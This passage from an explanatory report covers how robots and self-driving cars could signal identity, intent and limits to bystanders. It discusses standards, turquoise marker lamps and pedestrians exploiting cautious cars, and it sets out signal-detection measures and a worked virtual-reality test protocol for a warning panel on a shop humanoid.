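EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace accidents, explains that until the Commission acts, makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one published standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

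### What the technical standards leave open

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but regulators and buyers often treat them as the expected level of safety. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It covers hazards such as excessive speed and force, and how far a robot must stay from a worker. It does not appear to prescribe how a robot should convey its intent or confidence. It also excludes service robots and consumer products, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop.

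Another standard in development, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must balance actively, including two-legged ones. It should help people who work near humanoids, but it too is for industrial sites. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies focused on physical safety, with less on standards or social and ethical questions.

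IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to addressing the bystander's problem. It treats users and the general public as separate groups with different needs, and sets out levels of transparency that a buyer or regulator can ask for. At the higher levels, a user can ask a robot why it did something or what it would do in a given situation. Someone with two seconds to step round a delivery robot has no time for such questions, and the standard doesn't specify a common light or sound that people could learn once and recognise on every robot.

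HRI4Humanoids, a working group on interaction standards for humanoids, may go into more detail. Its survey of experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, lists seven kinds of behaviour the group wants to cover: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, sound and timing. These are channels of communication, and the list has no category for a robot's limits or uncertainty. The group could still make the signals sent through these channels less misleading. For instance, a standard on gaze could allow a robot to turn its face towards a person only when its software has detected her.

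China's planned standards could also give robots a way to signal their limitations. In August 2026, its industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, including methods for grading what the robots can do (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). A maker could print the grade on the robot, like the energy rating on a fridge. But a good grade for lifting boxes might make people overestimate the robot's ability to detect a toddler, so the label would need to name the ability it rates.

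The table sorts the legal rules by message.

| Message | Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies | People who interact directly with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| Identity | Chinese guidelines on robot research and development | Issued | Anyone who sees the marker |
| Identity | Chinese ethics standard for humanoids | Early draft | Anyone who notices the indication |
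| Intent | EU machinery law, warning before starting | Applies | People in the danger zone |
| Intent | EU Machinery Regulation, planned actions | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Operators |
| Limitation | EU machinery law, remaining dangers and faults | Applies | Users and people in danger |
| Limitation | AI requirements for machinery | Due by August 2028 | Mainly the organisation using the machine |
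| Uncertainty | None of these rules | – | – |

The gap in disclosure rules is easier to defend for uncertainty than for limits, because a law that made robots display badly calibrated confidence could mislead people nearby. Fixed limits don't depend on calibration, and makers already have to establish many of them for the manual, so displaying the few that could put passers-by at risk would take little extra work.

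### Turquoise lamps on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have produced the fullest debate about identity signals. People can recognise a robotaxi by its roof sensors. But some private cars that drive themselves for part of a journey look like ordinary cars, and their drivers may be watching a film.

SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, recommends in its document J3134 that cars with automated driving systems have a turquoise marker lamp that is lit while the system is driving. Drivers don't already associate turquoise with braking, turning or emergency vehicles. Makers need permission to use it because rules on vehicle lighting usually restrict colours.

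Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that it had permission to use lamps that show when a car is driving itself, on test cars in California and on production cars in Nevada from the 2026 model year. Neither permit requires other companies to fit the lamps. Japan's transport ministry has instead asked makers to put a sticker on the back of automated cars. A sticker is cheap and can't burn out, but it doesn't show whether the software or the human is driving.

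A lamp can also mislead people. In China, several makers have fitted turquoise lamps to driver-assistance cars that a driver still has to supervise. Someone who sees the lamp may think the car is driving itself and ignore a driver who is waving at her to stop, which would make her less safe than if the car had no lamp.

The public strongly supports labels on self-driving vehicles. In a British survey of about 4,800 people by Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London, 87% agreed that it must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself, and only 4% disagreed. Among a smaller group of experts, 44% agreed and 28% disagreed. The survey measured opinions about what people are owed, so it can't show whether labels would help anyone cross a road more safely.

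A label could still help. A pedestrian who sees the lamp knows not to rely on eye contact with the person in the driver's seat. A driver behind can leave more space in case the car brakes for something a human would ignore. Police can tell whether a driver who is reading is breaking the law. Consent is another argument for a label, since people who share the road with an experimental technology may have a right to know where it is, even if knowing doesn't change what they do.

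### Will people bully a marked car?

Some companies fear that a label would invite abuse. In 2016 Volvo planned to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked, because one of its engineers expected other drivers to challenge marked cars by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way.

Adam Millard-Ball (2018) gave the worry a theoretical basis in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* by treating an encounter at a crossing as a game of chicken. Both sides want to go first, and both lose badly if neither gives way. A pedestrian usually yields to a human driver because the driver may be drunk, distracted or aggressive. If she knows that an autonomous car will always stop, she can step out whenever she likes and make it wait.

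A label identifying self-driving cars can help a pedestrian decide when to cross. Suppose, as before, that stepping out in front of a car that doesn't yield is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, so she should cross only if the car is more than 99.9% likely to yield. Suppose also that human drivers yield 98% of the time, self-driving cars yield 99.99% of the time, and half of the cars on the street are self-driving.

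| What she can tell | Chance that the car yields | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all the cars look alike | About 99% | Wait |
| A person is driving | 98% | Wait |
| The car is driving itself | 99.99% | Cross |

If labels identify self-driving cars, a pedestrian who would otherwise wait for every car steps out in front of them, with an expected loss one-tenth that of waiting. This saves her time but delays their passengers. If 20 people do this along a taxi's route and each delays it by eight seconds, the journey takes two minutes and 40 seconds longer.

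"Bullying" is an odd word for this, since the pedestrian has made a sensible decision. Millard-Ball thinks cities could become better for pedestrians as a result. He also expects that self-driving cars would be slow in busy areas, which might put off buyers, or that governments might respond with fences and stricter rules against crossing. Whether a label does harm here depends partly on whether a city values pedestrians' time more than that of people in cars.

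The argument assumes that the label is accurate and that pedestrians know how reliable the cars are. If the cars were actually 99.5% reliable, a pedestrian who crossed to save one wait would, on average, lose the equivalent of five. Overtrust could therefore do more harm than deliberate exploitation, and it would hurt the pedestrian more than the passenger.

People do deliberately abuse self-driving cars. In Chandler, Arizona, they attacked Waymo's test vehicles at least 21 times in about two years, according to a newspaper count from 2018. They slashed tyres, threw rocks and tried to force cars off the road. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The following year, two men there stood in front of a Waymo, which stayed still while they asked the woman inside for her phone number. A car's caution can therefore put a passenger at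 risk as well as delay her.

But these people recognised the cars without a lamp, by their sensors and company markings, so the incidents are evidence about cautious, conspicuous cars and not about the effect of adding a label. The disguised car in Nottingham gave way to everyone, and most pedestrians walked across at their usual speed. However, that study lasted only three days, too short for residents to learn that they could force a car to give way.

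Hiding the label would protect ordinary-looking cars only for a while, since regular road users may come to recognise their driving style, and it would do nothing for a robotaxi or a pavement robot. Operators can instead make exploitation less attractive. In *When should the chicken cross the road?* (2018), Charles Fox and colleagues modelled a game in which a car and a pedestrian signal their intentions only by their positions. They found that the best strategy for both has to include some chance of letting a collision happen, and suggested that other forms of signalling might reduce that chance. The horn could be a much milder penalty than a collision. If a blast of the horn bothers a pedestrian more than a ten-second wait, she has a reason to wait even when she is certain the car will stop. But the horn also bothers everyone else on the street, including the person who stepped out by mistake.

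In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo had programmed its cars to drive more assertively, partly so that they wouldn't hold up traffic. This makes them harder to exploit, but it also makes an identity signal less informative. A pedestrian who has learned over several years that these cars always wait for her may find that they wait less often after a software update, even though a turquoise lamp would look the same.

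## How could a signal be tested before robots carry it?

Before a regulator requires robots to carry a lamp or a notice, or a company fits one, someone has to test whether it makes the people nearby safer. A convincing test has to establish four things, in this order.

| What the test has to show | Measure |
|---|---|
| Untrained people notice the signal | Share who look at it, or can describe it afterwards, when nobody has mentioned it |
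| They understand it | Share who can say, from the signal alone, what the robot will do and what they should do |
| They act better with it | How often they rely on the robot when it works and when it fails, compared with no signal |
| They stay safe when it is wrong or missing | Share within the robot's reach the first time the signal fails |

People can respond correctly to a signal without understanding it. A pedestrian may wait only because the car is still going fast, and with only two options she has a fair chance of guessing right. Kaß, Schoch and colleagues therefore measure both understanding and behaviour in *Standardized Test Procedure for External Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* (2020). They also criticise studies that explained a display to participants before asking them to judge it, since people on the street won't get an explanation.

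### Why trust ratings aren't enough

A questionnaire can help show whether people noticed a lamp and what they took it to mean, but it can't show where they would step. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. On average, people who reported more trust were only slightly more likely to depend on the automation. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, so a company that measured only ratings would overestimate how much it had changed people's behaviour.

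In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 military aviators in a simulator and found that neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their trust ratings predicted how much they used the automation. With so few people, only a strong link would have shown up, but the result fits the review.

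A test that relies only on people's ratings can also underestimate a signal's benefit. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people failed at fewer tasks when a robot reported its chances of success beforehand, but their trust ratings rose only slightly.

Most researchers still measure trust by asking people about it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of studies on unsettlingly humanlike machines, counted 46 that measured trust only by self-report and seven that inferred it from decisions or actions. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that the most common method, used in 26.5% of the robot studies it reviewed, was a questionnaire that researchers had written for their own study.

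*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a scale on which people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. This kind of question is worth keeping because researchers who know the true percentage can check the answer. But the answer still concerns past encounters and gives little indication of what the person will do when the signal is wrong.

### Caution and discernment

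To measure whether people rely on a robot appropriately, researchers need two rates: how often people rely on it when it works, and how often they rely on it when it fails. A good signal keeps the first rate high and lowers the second. *Signal detection theory*, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, turns the two rates into a measure of discernment and a measure of caution:

sensitivity *d′* = z(rate when it works) − z(rate when it fails)

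bias *β* = exp(−½ × [z(rate when it works) + z(rate when it fails)] × *d′*)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity of zero means people rely on a failing robot as often as on a working one. A bias above 1 means people are reluctant to rely on the robot, and a bias below 1 means they are inclined to. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) used the same formulas to measure how well people told hazardous scenes from safe ones.

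In an invented example, one lamp flickers with no clear meaning and makes people nervous, and another comes on mainly when the robot is about to fail. As in the earlier examples, losses are counted in waits, and relying on a failing robot counts as 1,000 waits.

| | No lamp | Vague lamp | Informative lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the robot when it works | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Rely on the robot when it fails | 60% | 31% | 31% |
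| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.78 |
| Bias (*β*) | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Loss in 10,000 encounters, if 10 are failures | 7,000 | 6,100 | 4,100 |
| Loss in 10,000 encounters, if 1 is a failure | 1,600 | 3,300 | 1,300 |

The vague lamp nearly halves the share of people who rely on a failing robot, but it also makes people rely less on a working one. Testing only failures would hide the second effect and make the lamp look successful. People's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell a failing robot from a working one, hasn't changed, so a permanent warning sticker might have had the same effect.

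Extra caution isn't always bad. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best bias depends on how likely each situation is and on the costs and benefits of each response. For the robot, it works out as:

best *β* = (chance of failure × extra loss from relying on a failing robot) ÷ (chance of success × loss from holding back needlessly)

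If the robot fails in 10 of 10,000 encounters, the best bias is 1.0, and the vague lamp moves people's bias towards that value. If the robot fails in only 1 of 10,000, the best bias is 0.1, and the vague lamp doubles people's losses. The informative lamp helps in both cases, so a company should check that a signal raises sensitivity before counting extra caution as a benefit.

People may also respond sensibly when the lamp is lit but carelessly when it is dark, so a test should report their behaviour separately for each case. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) similarly calculates one criterion for when an alarm sounds and another for when it doesn't, because the chance of danger differs.

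The formulas don't work at 0% or 100%, because z is infinite there. The hazard study replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5 ÷ *n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of trials. If none of 20 people relied on a failing robot, the calculation would use 2.5% instead of 0%.

### What the existing procedures leave out

Kaß and colleagues' procedure tests whether people notice a car's display, whether they understand it and how it affects their behaviour. Participants walk, cycle or drive in a simulator with no right-of-way rules, so only the car's movement and display can guide them. The instructions don't mention the display. After some practice, an interviewer asks participants whether they noticed anything and what it meant. They then go through the same encounters with and without the display.

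To test understanding, the researchers blank the screen after the display comes on but before the car acts on it, then ask participants what the car will do next. A display passes if at least 85% of the answers are right in every situation. It fails if even one of 20 participants comes within a metre of a car that isn't giving way.

The display in these trials is always right, and Kaß and colleagues acknowledge that tests of misuse might need a different procedure. The trials also leave out poor visibility and encounters with more than one road user. *Test procedure for evaluating the human–machine interface of vehicles* (Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier procedure for displays inside the car, also excludes misuse.

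A dangerous display could do well on several of Kaß and colleagues' pass criteria. These require that, with the display on, people cross sooner, slow down less for a car that is giving way, and spend less of their time looking at the car. People who obeyed the display without checking the car would also do all of this, and they would be in the most danger when the display was wrong.

Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026), in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, propose a checklist of 223 questions instead of an experiment. It scores a display from 0 to 10 in each of seven categories, including cost, accessibility and ease of understanding. They tried it on four displays and on a car with no display. The car with no display scored highest, with 50.3% of the possible points, followed by a text display with 46.2%.

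This doesn't show that people are better off without displays. The checklist scores ease of understanding by the share of time in which people respond as intended after nine encounters. In an experiment where people held down a button while they felt safe to cross, that share was 65% with no display and 74% to 79% with one. But the category covers eight groups, from child pedestrians to older drivers, and data existed only for adult pedestrians. The other seven groups counted as zero, which reduced the text display's advantage to 0.14 points. The text display lost ten times as many points for its cost. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon weighted all the categories equally and say that this may not be the best choice.

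A display earns points on the checklist if it can announce faulty sensors or an unavoidable collision, but none of the questions cover what people do when the display itself is wrong. The text display also earns points for addressing the pedestrian directly with "Walk". Kaß and colleagues advise against such instructions because someone else may think the message is meant for them.

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) collects measures for robots that report how well they expect to do. The measures cover four stages: the robot's estimate, its message, the person's understanding, and the robot's interpretation of the person's response. Understanding includes whether the person takes in the message, comprehends it, and can predict what will happen.

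One of their measures, *forecasting time*, is the time between the prediction of a failure and the failure. It would be especially useful for bystanders. If a shopper needs two seconds to get out of a robot's reach, a correct warning one second ahead comes too late. But Norton and colleagues explicitly leave bystanders out. They assume a partner who gave the robot its task and can ask "Why is your confidence low?", and they note that some measures still need experimental validation.

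### How many people a failure trial needs

None of these procedures includes trials in which the signal is wrong. Such trials need many participants, because a wrong signal can surprise each person only once. In the car-display experiment, 35% of people were in the road the first time the display failed, and far fewer were the second time. Testing 30 people with ten failures each therefore can't replace testing 300 people with one failure each.

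If nobody in a trial of *n* people makes a dangerous mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. This limit is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no mistakes, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5%. With 20 people, the limit is about 14%, which is why Kaß and colleagues take 20 passes out of 20 as support for a pass rate of 85%. To show that fewer than 1% of people would make the mistake, researchers need about 300 people and no mistakes.

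| Mistakes in the trial | People needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Researchers have to choose the row before the trial starts. If they keep adding people until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. They should also plan for the chance that a good signal fails. A signal that misleads one person in 200 is at half the 1% limit, but a trial of 299 people would finish without a mistake only 22% of the time. A larger trial that allows a few mistakes makes a good signal more likely to pass.

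### Regulars, groups and people the average hides

People who live near a delivery robot may see its lamp work hundreds of times before it fails. To test how that experience affects them, researchers could split participants into three groups and show them the first wrong signal after one, ten or 50 correct encounters. Each person would still provide only one response to a first failure, and comparing the groups would show whether experience makes people more or less careful.

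Signals also need to be tested with groups of robots and people. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2023), in *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, found 16 experiments on car displays with several vehicles or several pedestrians. Eleven used virtual reality and only one took place on public roads. In one experiment, people were more willing to cross when a car's display came on than when there was no display, even though the car was giving way to somebody else. In another, two cars played spoken messages at the same time, and some participants heard only one message or an echo. Two robots in a shop aisle could cause the same confusion.

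People in groups also copy one another, so a trial can have fewer independent decisions than participants. If 300 participants walk in threes and each group does what its leader does, the researchers have observed only 100 decisions. A trial without mistakes then shows that the mistake rate is below 3%, not below 1%.

Some people may face more danger than the average suggests. If ten of the 300 participants are blind and none of them makes a mistake, the true error rate among blind people could still be as high as 26%. To claim that its signal protects blind shoppers, a company has to recruit many more of them and test the spoken version, since they can't see the lamp. Wheelchair users may need longer to back out of an aisle, so researchers should measure whether a warning leaves them enough time. Kaß and colleagues also consider it important to test children, who may understand a signal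 differently and run towards a robot that adults avoid.

Distraction is easier to include in a test. Researchers can give half of the participants a phone task, such as answering messages while they walk. A signal that works only for people already watching the robot adds little for distracted people, who most need it.

### From video to the shop floor

Each way of testing can rule out some bad signals before anyone faces a greater risk.

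| Stage | What researchers can learn | Deliberately wrong signals? |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Whether attentive people misread the signal | Yes |
| Virtual reality | Where people walk, and whether they step back in time | Yes |
| Real robot with a hidden operator | Whether people notice the signal on a real body, in ordinary light and noise | Only with volunteers and a robot that can't hurt them |
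| Monitored deployment | What people do after months of real errors and false alarms | No |

Kaß and colleagues complain that researchers who use video, virtual reality or hidden operators often record only simplified behaviour, such as a button press or a single step. Kaß's team still considers virtual reality the best option for studying pedestrians, provided that participants can walk freely while the equipment tracks their bodies.

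Researchers need the test to be realistic, but they must not hurt or terrify anyone. They can lock a real robot's motors and record whether a volunteer was standing where its arm would have swung. They can tell volunteers beforehand that the robot may make mistakes, without saying when, and let them stop at any time. Afterwards they have to explain that they made the signal wrong on purpose. A young child may still believe that the light means nothing even after this explanation, so it seems better to test children's understanding on a screen and leave out the false signal.

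Passers-by haven't agreed to take part in a study, so researchers shouldn't show them a false signal. In a monitored deployment, a company can switch the signal on in some shops and off in others, and count how often people are within reach when the robot makes an unplanned movement. This takes time, because if the robot fails once in 1,000 encounters, the company needs about 300,000 encounters to observe 300 failures.

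### A protocol for a humanoid in a shop

Suppose a company wants to put a panel on the chest of a humanoid robot that restocks shelves. The panel would glow white when the software has high confidence that it has detected everyone nearby, and would otherwise turn amber and show "Keep back".

The researchers build the shop in virtual reality and recruit 1,500 adults who have never seen the panel. Each participant has to fetch four items, and for each one she can either squeeze past the robot, within reach of its arm, or use the next aisle, which adds ten seconds. A small bonus for speed gives her a reason not to take the detour every time. The researchers tell participants that the robot may make mistakes but don't mention the panel.

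On the first three trips, the robot stops for her. On the fourth, it swings its arm into the aisle, slowly enough that someone watching can stay clear. The researchers randomly assign 300 people to each of five conditions.

| Condition | Panel on trips 1 to 3 | Panel on trip 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | None | None |
| Accurate | White | Amber |
| Uninformative | White or amber, at random | White or amber, at random |
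| Wrong | White | White |
| Missing | White | Dark |

The uninformative panel is a control for the general caution that any warning light might cause. If it protects people as well as the accurate panel does, they are responding to the presence of a light and not to what it means.

Eye tracking on the first trip shows who noticed the panel. To test understanding, the researchers show a picture of the amber panel to another 100 newcomers, hide it, and ask them what the robot might do and what they would do. The main outcome is whether a person is within the robot's reach on the third trip, when the robot works, and on the fourth, when it fails. The results might look like this.

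| Condition | Within reach, robot works | Within reach, robot fails | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Accurate | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Uninformative | 72% | 15% | 1.6 |
| Wrong | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Missing | 80% | 22% | 1.6 |

The company has to write down its rule for rejecting the panel before it sees any results, along with its reasons for excluding participants. It could reject the panel if any of these is true:

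1. Fewer than 85 of the 100 newcomers say that amber means they should stay away.
2. Sensitivity with the accurate panel isn't clearly higher than with the uninformative one.
3. Once the software's missed failures are counted, the panel doesn't clearly reduce the share of people within reach of a failing robot.
4. The dark panel could plausibly leave ten percentage points more people within reach than no panel at all.

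For the third test, the company needs to know *m*, the share of failures that the robot's software detects in time. If *a* is the share of people within reach with the accurate panel and *w* the share with the wrong one, then:

share within reach of a failing robot = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *w*

If the software detects 90% of failures, the share is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, compared with 20% without the panel. With 300 people in each condition, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 6 to 17 percentage points, so the panel passes. If the software detects only half of the failures, the share is 22.5% and the panel does harm. The shares with and without the panel are equal when the software detects about 57% of failures, so the panel's safety depends on how well each robot's software detects them.

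The panel also passes the fourth test, but narrowly. The share of people within reach was two points higher with a dark panel than with no panel, and the interval extends to about 8.5 points.

The accurate panel in this trial never gives a false alarm, which makes it a best case. A panel that fails here needs no further testing. If it passes, the researchers should repeat the trial with the false alarms that the robot's software produces, because shoppers may stop responding to amber if most warnings are false.

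For a humanoid heavy enough to cause serious injury, the company might also require that no more than 1% of people be within reach when the panel is wrong. To meet that limit, nobody in a test of 300 people could be within reach, and in this example 120 were. With no panel, 60 people were within reach of the failing robot, and even with an accurate panel 15 were, so the company would have to make the robot stop more reliably or keep it out of the aisles while the shop is open.
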